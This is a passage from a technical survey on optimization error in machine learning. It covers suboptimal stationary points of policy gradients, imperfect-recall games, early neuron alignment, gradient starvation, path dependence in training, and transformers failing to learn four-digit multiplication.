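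Requiring a policy class to be closed under policy improvement is stricter than requiring it to contain the best policy, but a closed class can still be small. In linear-quadratic control, the state changes linearly, costs are quadratic, and a linear policy multiplies the state by a fixed matrix. Improving a linear policy gives another linear policy, so gradient descent over linear policies has no suboptimal stationary points, even though the cost is not convex. The same is true of some stopping problems in which the policy is a single threshold.

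For tasks with a fixed number of steps and separate policy parameters for each step, Bhandari and Russo replace closure with the weaker requirement that the class contain an optimal policy. They also need a well-behaved one-step problem and a starting distribution that covers every stage of the task. They argue backwards from the end. At a stationary point the last step must be optimal, so the one before it must be too. The result would not apply to a blind agent in a version of the two-state problem with a deadline. With two steps left, staying on the left costs 1.8 and switching costs 2, so the best action depends on a state the agent can't see.

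The condition on the starting distribution matters even when the policy is unrestricted. DeWeese and Qu describe a corridor of seven squares in which the agent sees its position and always starts on square 4. The reward per step is 1 on square 1, 20 on square 7, and −3 on squares 5 and 6. With a discount factor of 0.9, always moving left has a return of 7.29 and always moving right has a return of 140.67, but always moving left is still a stationary point. An agent that follows it never visits squares 5 to 7, so the gradient contains no information about what to do there, and stepping right once before going back to the old policy reduces the return.

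### Why the gradient misses longer deviations

DeWeese and Qu trace the two-state trap to how a stochastic policy draws its actions. Suppose training raises θ from 0 to a tiny value d. If the agent draws each action independently, the probability of an episode is proportional to d if it has one move to the right and to d² if it has two. As d shrinks, d² becomes negligible beside d. The slope at θ = 0 therefore depends only on episodes in which the agent goes right once and left at every other step.

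Testing a single move is not enough in this problem. Suppose the agent starts on the left, goes right for k steps and then returns to always going left. The switch has a cost of 2, staying on the right has no cost, and always going left from there has a cost of 6, discounted by 0.8ᵏ. The total is 2 + 6 × 0.8ᵏ, compared with 5 for never leaving the left. For k = 1, 2, 3 and 4 the total is 6.80, 5.84, 5.07 and 4.46, so the agent must go right for at least four steps to lower its cost.

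Game theory has the same result for forgetful players. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies finite games in which a single player can't tell certain decision points apart, sometimes including points on the same path. It proves that the stationary points of the player's expected payoff are exactly the policies that the player would have no reason to change at any single decision. In this test, the player reaches a decision and considers taking a different action just this once, while the policy stays fixed everywhere else. The player assigns each point it could be at a probability proportional to the expected number of visits to that point, which is how the absent-minded driver arrived at a probability of 0.6 for being at the first exit.

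The proof rests on an identity. If U is the expected payoff and I is a group of indistinguishable decision points, then

∂U/∂π(a | I) = (expected visits to I) × (expected payoff from taking a once at I)

To first order, shifting a little probability from one action to another therefore raises U only if using the new action once would raise the expected payoff.

We can do the same arithmetic for the two-state agent by treating the discount as a 20% chance that the episode ends after each step. If the agent always goes left, it makes 5 decisions on average, 4.6 of them on the left, so the probability that it is on the left when it decides is 0.92. One move right would raise its expected cost by 0.92 × 1.8 − 0.08 × 1.2 = 1.56, so it would keep going left. Multiplying 1.56 by the 5 decisions gives the slope of 7.8 again.

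This kind of reasoning follows causal decision theory, in which a choice now does not change the agent's choices elsewhere. Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence of what the agent does at every indistinguishable point. An agent that reasons this way would compare 5.4 with 1.2 and go right. Tewolde and colleagues show that every optimal policy passes the evidential test and every policy that passes the evidential test passes the causal one, but neither statement holds in reverse. Gradient descent can therefore stop at a policy that fails the evidential test.

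Some policies that pass the causal test are not even local optima. In one of their games, the player can choose L, C or R at two points it can't tell apart. With its later choice held fixed, it earns 5 only by choosing L and then R, so its expected payoff is 5·p_L·p_R. Always choosing C earns 0, the lowest payoff in the game, but the gradient there is also zero because raising only one of the two probabilities earns nothing. A search that starts exactly there won't move, but one that starts with any chance of both L and R will leave, since raising either probability then increases the payoff. Noise would therefore be enough to move training away from this stationary point, whereas the two-state agent would return to θ = 0 after small amounts of noise because the slope would push it back.

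### Testing a policy for several steps

DeWeese and Qu propose a k-step policy gradient. During training, the agent draws a deterministic policy, follows it for k steps, and then draws again. With k = 1, this is ordinary training. In the two-state problem, the agent draws "always right" with probability θ and "always left" otherwise.

Let Qᵏ(s, π′) be the expected cost of starting in state s, following the deterministic policy π′ for k steps and then drawing afresh every k steps. If p_θ is the distribution from which the agent draws, the gradient is

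∇J = (1/(1 − γᵏ)) · E[Qᵏ(s, π′)·∇log p_θ(π′)]

where the expectation is over the states in which the agent draws a new policy and over the policies it draws there. This has the same form as the ordinary policy gradient, with k-step trials of whole policies in place of single actions.

For the two-state problem we can work out the new cost curves exactly:

| k | Cost as a function of θ | Starts that end at always left |
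|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 + 7.80θ − 12.00θ² | θ below 0.325 |
| 2 | 5.4 + 1.13θ − 5.33θ² | θ below 0.106 |
| 3 | 5.4 − 1.05θ − 3.15θ² | none |

Three steps are enough here. At k = 3, the agent loses only 0.07 by trying the right from the left state and gains 2.93 by trying it from the right state. If it always started on the left, it would need k = 4 for trying the right to produce a gain. The two ends of the curve stay at 5.4 and 1.2 because an agent that always draws the same policy behaves the same way for every k. As k grows, the curve approaches the straight line between these ends.

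The method also helps agents that can't see one another. In another of DeWeese and Qu's examples, two agents each hold a 0 or a 1 and see only their own number. At each step they choose new numbers and receive a joint reward of 3 if both choose 0 or 10 if both choose 1, but they lose 5 for each agent that changes its number. Always choosing 0 is a stationary point with a value of 24.2, while always choosing 1 has a value of 95.8. With k = 3, the gradient leads away from the worse policy.

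Their general guarantee covers any point where the k-step gradient is zero and any local minimum on the boundary. The expected cost of a deterministic policy drawn from the distribution at such a point exceeds that of the best permitted deterministic policy by at most

8γᵏ·g_max/(1 − γ)

where g_max is the largest cost of a single step. If the k-step cost is smooth, projected gradient descent achieves this bound plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T updates. The bound is loose for the two-state problem. It equals 80 × 0.8ᵏ, which falls below the 4.2 gap between the two policies only at k = 14, although the trap has already gone at k = 3.

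The guarantee requires training to search over every probability distribution on the permitted deterministic policies. With 10 observations and 4 actions there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, such policies, so a large problem would need a compact way to represent the distribution, which the theorem might not cover. The analysis also uses exact gradients, and estimating gradients takes more computation when trials are longer. The guarantee compares the result only with the best deterministic policy, and a random policy can do better, as in the absent-minded driver's problem.

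### How much a bad stationary point can cost

Without a change of method, the loss depends on how much the merged states differ. In *Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States*, Russo (2020) considers policies that merge states into groups and treat all states in a group alike. Let Q_π(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and following policy π afterwards. The aggregation error ε is the largest difference between Q_π(s, a) and Q_π(s′, a) over all permitted policies π, actions a, and pairs of states s and s′ in the same group.

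Russo proves that a stationary point falls short of the best unrestricted policy by at most 2ε per period if the agent has some chance of starting in each group. At a stationary point, the policy's action in a group is the best one on average over the group's states, so for any alternative action, it is at least as good in at least one of those states. Moving to another state in the group changes the value of each of the two actions by at most ε, so the chosen action is never more than 2ε worse than the alternative. Averaging these losses over time gives the bound of 2ε per period.

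If the merged states are nearly alike, suboptimal stationary points may still exist, but they can't lose much. In the two-state example the states are far from alike. The next state depends only on the action, so the Q-values differ only in the immediate cost, by 1 for going left and by 2 for going right. So ε is 2 and the bound is 4 per period. No policy could lose more than 2 per period here, so the bound is no help. The actual loss from always going left is 0.2 × 4.2 = 0.84 per period.

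Even with the same grouping, the search method also affects how good the learned policy is. Approximate policy iteration estimates the value of each action for a whole group, then switches completely to the actions with the highest estimates. Russo constructs problems in which its loss per period never falls below about γε/(4(1 − γ)). At γ = 0.99 that is nearly 25ε, compared with at most 2ε for a stationary point of the policy gradient. In a simulation with 200 states, approximate policy iteration found the optimal policy on its second round, then left it and ended up alternating between two poor ones. Projected gradient ascent converged to the optimal policy. Policy gradients did better because they make small changes that improve the agent's actual reward, whereas approximate policy iteration makes large changes based on biased estimates.

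These worst-case results don't show how often training gets stuck. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several gradient-based methods on 61 problems with forgetful agents. In some, an agent can't tell a safety test from real deployment. In others, it searches for members of hidden groups and has to forget the unsuitable candidates it has checked. They also ran a commercial solver that can certify a global optimum. It finished on six of the problems they tabulate in detail, and on all six the gradient-based methods' median result over 12 random starts matched the optimum.

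Those six problems were among the smallest. On a randomly generated problem with about 42,000 decision-tree nodes, the solver found a policy worth 0.69 before it ran out of time, while AMSGrad, a variant of gradient descent, converged to a median of 0.65. The researchers also constructed a problem in which all their gradient-based methods converge to a stationary point that can be arbitrarily far below the optimum.

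## How early training can lead a network to a worse solution

In the two-state problem, a restriction on the policy kept training from reaching the best behaviour. A network with far more neurons than it needs can also end up at a poor solution, because early changes to its weights affect which later changes will help.

### The belief that large networks have no harmful local minima

Researchers in the 1990s and early 2000s worried that gradient training would get stuck in poor local optima. Between about 2014 and 2020, many came to believe that in a large enough network every local optimum is about as good as the global one. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) attributes the change to the practical success of large networks, arguments from statistical physics and some influential experiments. In one experiment from 2015,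 the loss fell steadily along a straight line from a network's initial weights to its final ones, as it would on a convex curve. Later work questioned that result. The experiment also couldn't show whether a better solution existed elsewhere, because the line ended at the solution training had found.

Theorists have proved parts of this belief for networks with one hidden layer. *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2025) reviews two groups of results. The first group applies to very wide networks with large initial weights. Each weight barely moves during training, so the output is almost a linear function of the weights and the squared error is almost convex. Gradient descent reaches zero training loss exponentially fast, but the network hardly learns any new features and may do badly on unseen data.

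The second group allows smaller initial weights but assumes infinitely many neurons, whose weights together cover every direction. As long as the loss can still fall, some neuron points in a direction where its growth would reduce the loss. Chizat and Bach's 2018 proof also needs a smooth activation function. Wojtowytsch's 2020 proof covers the popular ReLU function, max(0, z), which has a kink at zero, but it requires infinite data.

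Safran and Shamir proved in 2018 that harmful local optima exist at ordinary widths for ReLU networks that learn to imitate a "teacher" network. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) followed training from 10,000 starting points and found that a network with as many neurons as its teacher often got stuck, but with one extra neuron nearly every run reached zero loss. Extra width doesn't always remove the bad optima, though. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) proves that for a certain teacher with three neurons, a network with positive output weights has a suboptimal local minimum at every width from three upwards. The proof doesn't establish how often training ends there.

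There are now similar guarantees for small transformers. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections*, study one layer with a single attention head and a feedforward network. They prove that under suitable initial weights the training loss Φ satisfies

Φ(next step) ≤ (1 − μα)·Φ(this step)

where μ is the learning rate. If μα is 0.01, the loss is below 0.005% of its initial value after 1,000 steps. The constant α is positive only if certain matrices computed from the initial weights and the data don't collapse distinct directions into one. Residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output, help to prevent this collapse. The result is local, since it assumes that training starts from weights that meet these conditions.

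*Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers* (2026) allows several attention heads, but its proof keeps the weights near their starting values. The required network width grows only with the logarithm of the number of training examples, whereas in an earlier guarantee it grew with the square. For a million examples, the logarithm is about 14 and the square is a trillion, before multiplying by constants.

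Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent*, let the weights move further but make stronger assumptions about the task. The attention in their one-layer model depends only on token positions, the inputs are random Gaussian vectors, and the targets come from a family of functions that the model can reproduce exactly. After T steps, the gap between the model's loss and the optimum is proportional to 1/T. None of the three results covers a deep language model, and transformers fail to learn some tasks that they can represent.

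### A wide network that fails to fit three points

Even a single ReLU neuron can start with weights from which training never reaches an optimal solution. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) gives conditions under which this happens with two training examples. Suppose the inputs are x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (−0.5, 1), and both targets are 1. The neuron's output is max(0, w·x), so w = (1, 1.5) fits both examples.

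If the neuron starts at w = (−0.1, 0.05), then w·x₁ is −0.1. The output on x₁ is 0, and a small change to w leaves it at 0, so this example contributes nothing to the gradient. The error on x₂ moves w in the direction of x₂, which makes w·x₁ more negative because x₁·x₂ is negative. Training ends at w = (−0.46, 0.77), where the neuron fits x₂ exactly and still outputs 0 on x₁.

We might expect a wide network to avoid this, because some of its other neurons will start out active on x₁. Boursier and Flammarion's counterexample shows how early training can take away that advantage. Their network computes

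h(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ·max(0, wⱼ·x)

where wⱼ holds the input weights of neuron j and aⱼ is its output weight. Their theorem covers a range of datasets with three points. One of these has inputs −0.9, 0 and 0.9 with targets 1, 0.1 and 1. Each input also has a second coordinate equal to 1, so a neuron's two input weights act as a slope and an intercept. The targets form a V, which two neurons can fit exactly:

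h(x) = max(0, 0.05 + 1.056x) + max(0, 0.05 − 1.056x)

All the initial weights are small, and each neuron's output weight is at least as large in magnitude as its input weights taken together. The last condition ensures that output weights never change sign. Training then goes through three phases.

**Alignment.** While the weights are tiny, the output is close to zero everywhere, so the error at each point is roughly its target. All three errors are positive, so if a neuron has a positive output weight, every point that activates it pulls its input weights towards that point, and none pushes them away.

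A neuron whose input weights start in the direction (1, −0.5) is active only at x = 0.9, so it could become the right arm of the V. The error there pulls it towards (0.9, 1), which raises its intercept until it is also active at x = 0. The combined pull is then towards (0.9, 1.1). Weights in that direction would also make it active at x = −0.9, since 1.1 − 0.81 is positive, so it is soon active at all three points. The horizontal pulls from the left and right points then cancel, and the neuron turns towards (0, 1), which gives a flat line.

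Every neuron with a positive output weight does the same, except those that were inactive at all three points, which never move. Neurons with negative output weights shrink.

The initial weights must be small so that this turning finishes before the network's output matters. In this example, aligned neurons grow exponentially at a rate of about 0.7 per unit of time, so they take about 10 units to grow from 0.001 to 1 and about 20 to grow from 0.000001 to 1, but turning takes about the same time in both cases.

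**Growth.** The aligned neurons grow together and act as one large neuron. Their common direction may shift as they grow, and their combined output approaches the straight line that best fits the data by least squares. For these three points, that line is flat at a height of 0.7.

**Convergence.** Once the network reaches the flat line, it stays there. The remaining errors are +0.3, −0.6 and +0.3, which cancel exactly for a neuron that is active at all three points, so its gradient is zero. A neuron with a positive output weight that was active only at x = 0.9 could still reduce the loss, but none remain after the alignment phase. A neuron with a negative output weight can't help, whatever its direction, because lowering the network's output at the middle point would lower it at the two ends by at least as much in total.

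Two neurons are enough to bring the approximation error to zero, so all the remaining loss is optimization error. Adding neurons would not help, because training fails whenever the initial weights are below a certain size, and that size doesn't depend on the network's width. This is compatible with the proofs of Chizat and Bach and of Wojtowytsch, because the ReLU is not smooth and the dataset is finite. In Boursier and Flammarion's run on a similar dataset, the neurons had aligned by about iteration 3,000, while the output was still close to zero. After two million iterations, the network was still at the least-squares line.

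Larger initial weights can prevent this failure. Starting the output weights smaller than the input weights can also prevent it, because some output weights then change sign and the neurons keep covering every direction. Boursier and Flammarion suspect that similar failures are common when there are many more examples than input dimensions, but they haven't proved it. In another of their experiments, the network ended up equivalent to five neurons on data that required eight. *Compressive Sensing* (2026), a survey, describes extending the work on alignment beyond two layers as a largely open problem.

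The objective still helps predict the result. The flat line is the best fit a single neuron can give, and the five-neuron network also seemed to be the best of its size. Early alignment determined how complex the solution would be, and training then optimized within that limit.

An engineer may want a simple solution even if it has a worse score. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay* (2025) trained networks on data generated by a single neuron, with a penalty on large weights. From small initial weights, training ended at a suboptimal local minimum in which all the neurons pointed in one direction and the network had about the same total weight as the neuron that generated the data. From larger initial weights, training reached the global minimum, a network with smaller weights that fitted the data at least as well.

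### Gradient starvation

In the three-point example, the errors that could have moved the network toward a better solution cancelled out. In other cases, such errors can become too small to change what the network learns. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for cases in which common features slow the learning of rarer ones.

Suppose a classifier has two features, with values (3, 1) for every example in one class and (−3, −1) for every example in the other. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Its margin m is this sum, with the sign flipped for the second class, so a positive margin means a correct answer. The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and the error signal that drives learning is 1/(1 + e^m). This signal is 0.5 at the start, when m = 0, but only 0.018 once m reaches 4. Both weights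 share it, so learning from the strong feature slows learning from the weak one.

If the weights start at zero and the steps are very small, the margin after time t satisfies

m + e^m = 1 + S·t

where S is the sum of the squared feature values. It is 10 with both features and 1 with the weak feature alone. When both are present, the weak feature supplies a tenth of the margin.

| Training time | Weak feature's contribution to the margin, trained alone | The same, trained with the strong feature |
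|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 0.69 |

At time 100, the classifier trained on both features has a training loss of about 0.001. On examples without the strong feature, it gives the correct class a probability of only 67%, compared with 99% for the classifier trained on the weak feature alone. This difference matters if the weak feature is more reliable than the strong one outside the training data.

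*Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows this effect in a network with 500 hidden neurons that sorts points in a plane into two classes. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. When the researchers shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could separate them by a small margin, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the data. Training for longer, switching to another optimizer and adding several standard regularizers did not restore the curved boundary. As long as the easier feature leaves some examples misclassified, those examples keep producing large errors from which the network can learn other features.

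The paper gives a formal definition in which feature i starves feature j if

dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0

where s_i is the strength of feature i in the data and z_j* is the trained network's response to feature j. It proves that the stronger of two coupled features starves the weaker, assuming two classes and a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its weights. The loss in this theorem includes a penalty on large weights, and the starvation is present at the optimum of that loss. A starved network can therefore have no optimization error at all. The paper's remedy is to change the objective by penalizing large outputs instead of large weights, and with this change the network learned the curved boundary again.

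### Path dependence

Path dependence is the sensitivity of a trained model to the details of its training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. If it is high, a small change early on can greatly affect how the final model behaves, especially on unfamiliar inputs. If it is low, different runs produce much the same model, and we can predict the result without following the training. Some arguments about the motives of AI systems depend on how high path dependence is.

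The single neuron from earlier shows how the order of the data can matter. Suppose it starts at w = (0.1, 0.15), where it outputs 0.1 on both examples, and trains with a learning rate of 0.5. If it trains on x₂ first, w·x₁ falls from 0.1 to −0.125, and the neuron never responds to x₁ again. If it trains on x₁ first, it permanently stops responding to x₂ in the same way. If every step uses both examples, it fits both. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) explains that order can matter because each update changes the point at which training computes the next gradient. On a convex loss, the order does not affect the final solution, but on a non-convex loss it can determine which optimum training reaches.

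The two single-example orders end with the same loss but different functions. In real networks, too, we need to distinguish the path's effect on the score from its effect on the learned solution.

A language model's accuracy usually depends little on the path its training takes. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 training runs, ten for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs differed in their initial weights and in how the data was shuffled. Runs of the same size reached similar accuracy, except for two runs of the largest model whose loss spiked suddenly. The runs also learned linguistic information at similar stages. However, their agreement on individual multiple-choice questions was only about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

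*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) used some of the same models to measure how much predicted probabilities differed between runs. Between about steps 16 and 256, runs of every model learned overall word frequencies and became more alike. They then diverged until about step 2,000 as they began to use context, although the loss kept falling in every run. After that, runs of the larger models slowly became more alike again, while runs of the smallest ended about as far apart as they began. Runs agreed well on common words, but on rare words they agreed less at the end of training than at the start.

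*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tried to separate the effects of initial weights and data order, using runs in which only one of them changed. The kinds of text that contributed most to learning at each stage were similar in both cases, though data order may have mattered slightly more.

The clearest evidence for path dependence comes from testing networks on inputs unlike their training data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the runs started from the same pretrained model, and their accuracy on ordinary test examples was between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers also tested the models on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence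 does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), some of these models used syntax, while others mostly checked whether the two sentences shared the same words. Later work found that the two groups lie in separate basins of the loss. The training objective predicted each model's score to within about a percentage point, but not which rule the model had learned.

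Networks can learn the same function with different internal solutions. In *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026) study two-layer networks that learn a linear function. With four or more neurons, infinitely many solutions fit the function exactly, and gradient training would stay at any of them once it reached them. They prove that if the initial weights are small enough, every neuron turns towards one of two opposite directions, regardless of the other details of initialization, and the network fits the function as closely as desired.

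The starting weights do affect how much each neuron contributes. Among neurons that turn the same way, each one's share of the total contribution is roughly proportional to G², where G is half the sum of its initial output weight (in absolute value) and the component of its initial input weights in the final direction. Suppose two neurons start with weights of equal size, but one already points in the final direction and the other is at right angles to it. The first neuron's G is twice the second's, so it ends up with 80% of their combined contribution and the second with 20%. In this case we can predict the network's function and general structure without knowing the initial weights, but we need them to predict what each neuron does.

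The effect of the initial weights also depends on the rest of the training procedure. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers from initial weights of many sizes. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) at a low learning rate and batches of 128, all the classifiers reached at least 99.5% accuracy on the training images, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% with the smallest initial weights to 58.6% with the largest. With Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, the gap in test accuracy was only 4.3 percentage points.

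Training for 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 300 left the gap for SGD almost unchanged. Das and colleagues propose that the starting point's influence on SGD fades with the sum of the squared learning rates over all steps, divided by the batch size. This quantity is about 17 times larger for 5,000 epochs than for 300, but a learning rate 100 times higher makes it 10,000 times larger. Raising the learning rate by that much cut the gap to 8.1 points. A well-tuned recipe with momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images eliminated the gap and reached 94.2% test accuracy. The experiments varied only the size of the initial weights, so networks that no longer depend on that size may still differ in other ways.

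*Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that researchers still have no standard way to separate the effects of the optimizer's stored state, the order of the data and the route through parameter space. Until they do, it will be hard to compare how path-dependent different training procedures are.

### Choosing a solution through the optimizer or the initial weights

If several solutions score about equally well, an engineer may be able to choose between them without changing the objective or the architecture. Pascanu and colleagues argue that researchers judge optimizers too much by speed and should also consider what kind of solution each one finds.

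In one experiment, the researchers trained small networks on three versions of a handwritten-digit task in sequence, with the pixels shuffled differently in each. They compared SGD, AdamW (a variant of Adam) and Shampoo, which also takes account of how changing one weight affects the gradients of others. In each of ten trials, all three optimizers started from the same weights, and the researchers tuned each optimizer's settings separately. Networks trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier tasks, and their internal activations occupied fewer dimensions.

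Another test trained a network on two digits at a time and never returned to earlier pairs. With Adam, the network ended up accurate only on the final pair, while with Shampoo it kept some accuracy on earlier ones. The objective at each stage covered only the current digits, so it did not favor solutions that preserved accuracy on earlier digits.

An engineer can also design an optimizer to favour solutions with a particular property. Pascanu and colleagues propose multiplying each weight's gradient by |θ|^β, where θ is the weight and β is a positive number. With β = 1, a weight of 0.01 moves 100 times more slowly than a weight of 1 with the same gradient. Small weights therefore tend to stay small, which makes them easier to remove after training. Earlier work produced sparse networks by redefining the weights in a way that has a similar effect. Pascanu and colleagues offer their examples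 more as thought experiments than as a new method, and the networks they trained were small. Their results show that the choice of optimizer can change the kind of solution a network reaches, but they don't show how large the effect would be in a frontier language model.

Initial weights can make an even larger difference. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, trained 430 models of four types: simple multilayer networks, convolutional networks (designed for images), LSTMs and transformers. They compared random initial weights with weights chosen by meta-learning, a procedure that practises on many related tasks to find a good starting point for new ones. If θ is the starting point, a single step on a new task gives

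θ′ = θ − α ⊙ ∇L(θ)

where L is the loss on the task's training examples and ⊙ means that each weight has its own step size in α. Meta-learning adjusts both θ and α so that θ′ does well on other examples from the same task.

One task was to sort handwritten characters into 20 classes after seeing five examples of each. The table shows accuracy on new characters after 200 training steps from random weights or one step from meta-learned weights.

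| Architecture | Random initial weights | Meta-learned initial weights |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer network | 28.5% | 75.3% |
| Convolutional network | 73.6% | 94.9% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% |

The transformer's low score from random weights came from its starting conditions, since the same architecture can reach 89.6%. The LSTM improved much less, so architecture still made a difference. On a simpler task, learning logical rules from five examples, meta-learning narrowed the range of accuracies from 64–73% to 82–86% across all architectures and ways of presenting the data.

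This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the initial weights, because meta-learning also chose the step sizes. The scores are for new examples, so a low score may reflect poor generalization rather than a failure to fit the training examples. Meta-learned weights also contain information from the practice tasks, which can be a disadvantage on a very different task. Bencomo and colleagues tested this with modular arithmetic, in which a network learns to find the remainder after division by a fixed number. The practice tasks used divisors from 1 to 20, and the test tasks used divisors from 21 to 40. For an LSTM that read the numbers in binary and saw 100 examples, the mean squared error was 112.8 from meta-learned weights, compared with 21.8 after ten steps from random weights.

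## Tasks that transformers can represent but fail to learn

A network's poor score could be due to its architecture or its training. If somebody has found weights with which the same network succeeds, either by working them out on paper or by training the network in another way, we can rule out the architecture and attribute the poor score to training.

Transformers have failed to learn several simple tasks that they can represent, such as multiplying two four-digit numbers and finding a route through a small graph. These failures occurred in particular training set-ups that required the network to give its answer immediately. Current language models can solve such problems by writing out intermediate steps or using a tool such as a calculator.

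### Four-digit multiplication

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads on 80,800 multiplication problems. Each example gave two four-digit numbers and their product, with the units digit first. The network got only about 1% of products completely right, even on its training examples. It stopped improving after 13 epochs, with digit-level accuracy at about 81% and no higher after 60.

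The researchers then trained an identical network with a method called implicit chain-of-thought. At first, every example included the written working between the question and the answer. After each epoch, they deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working, until none remained. By the end, this network, like the first, had to answer from the two numbers alone, and it got 100% of the test problems right. The architecture can therefore represent a solution, so the first network's failure is optimization error.

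To see what the first network was missing, number the digits from the units upwards, so that a₀ and b₀ are the units digits of the two numbers and c₀ is the units digit of the answer. Long multiplication computes a running sum at each position:

ĉ_k = (sum of aᵢbⱼ over all i + j = k) + carry from position k − 1

The answer digit c_k is the last digit of ĉ_k, and the rest is the carry. For 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965, the calculation runs as follows:

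| Position | Digit products | Carry in | Running sum | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 + 15 | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 + 3 + 15 | 1 | 19 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 + 0 + 3 + 40 | 1 | 49 | 9 |
| 4 | 15 + 0 + 8 | 4 | 27 | 7 |
| 5 | 15 + 0 | 2 | 17 | 7 |
| 6 | 40 | 1 | 41 | 1 |
| 7 | none | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each answer digit depends on every product at its own position and, through the carries, on every product at lower positions. The units digit depends on one product, while c₃ depends on ten, which involve all eight input digits. Bai and colleagues call these links long-range dependencies because they connect tokens far apart in the sequence.

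Two tests checked which links each network had learned. The first changed a single input digit and measured how much the scores for each answer digit moved, using 1,000 examples for every pair of positions. In the network with ordinary training, the middle answer digits did not respond correctly to the earlier input digits. The second test used a linear formula to estimate the running sum from the second layer's activations. The errors were much smaller for the network that had trained with written working.

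In the first layer of the successful network, each attention head attends to a pair of digits and stores information about their product at some position in the sequence. The second layer retrieves the products needed to predict each digit of the answer. For c₂, it retrieves a₂b₀ from the position of b₀, and a₁b₁ and a₀b₂ from the position of b₂.

With ordinary training, the loss on c₀ and c₁ fell to nearly zero almost at once. The loss on c₇ fell next, since the leading digits of the two numbers largely determine the leading digit of the product. The network eventually learned c₂ too, but never c₃ to c₆. Learning the easy digits may not help much with the others. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) found that transformers learn the answer digits semi-independently even when they multiply a five-digit number by a single digit.

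The arithmetic may explain why learning stalls on the middle digits. Suppose a network has worked out everything it needs for c₃ except one digit product. Its best guess is that the missing product ends in 0, which is true for 27% of pairs of random digits. If it lacks two products, its best guess is right 14.5% of the time, compared with 10% for a random digit. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore comes only when the calculation is almost complete, and earlier improvements barely reduce the loss.

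Bai and colleagues describe the result as a local optimum. Their evidence is that the loss stopped falling although the middle digits still produced gradients, which would also fit a saddle or a long, nearly flat stretch. In any case, they found a simple way out. They attached linear readouts to two attention heads in the second layer and trained them to predict the running sum at each answer digit. The full loss was

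L = L_LM + λ·L_aux

where L_LM is the ordinary loss on the answer, L_aux is the readouts' mean squared error and λ sets its weight. With this addition, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without seeing any written working. It learned c₀, c₁ and c₇ first and then worked inwards, finishing with c₅.

The extra term rewards partial progress without changing which answers score best, because correct multiplication was already optimal under the original loss. An estimate of the running sum that leaves out one product is usually closer than one that leaves out two, whereas the last digit may be wrong in both cases.

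Ordinary training still gave about 1% accuracy on a somewhat larger network with 12 layers and eight heads, and the middle digits stalled in the same way. Much larger models have done better. Bai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters levelled off at 95% accuracy.

Changing the training procedure can also make such a task learnable. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) cites a study that raised accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0% to 99.9% by combining several training techniques. Wei argues that the long-range dependencies in multiplication come from writing the numbers in a line and processing them in a fixed number of steps. If the digit products are arranged in a grid, every step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned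 the rule for one step from binary numbers of two to six digits. When applied repeatedly, it multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits without error.

However, Wei's network had help beyond the layout. The grid already contained the digit products, and training supplied the correct result of every step. Transformers given the same grid and training also learned to perform a single step perfectly, but their errors grew when they had to repeat it on larger grids.

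Another remedy is to have the model include its intermediate steps in the answer. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) breaks multiplication into short subtasks, such as multiplying two digits or adding a carry, and trains a language model on each one so that it can write out the whole calculation.

### The narrow output layer

In multiplication, the training signal for the middle digits reached the network but did not lead it to a solution. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) argues that a language model's last layer weakens the signal before it reaches the rest of the network.

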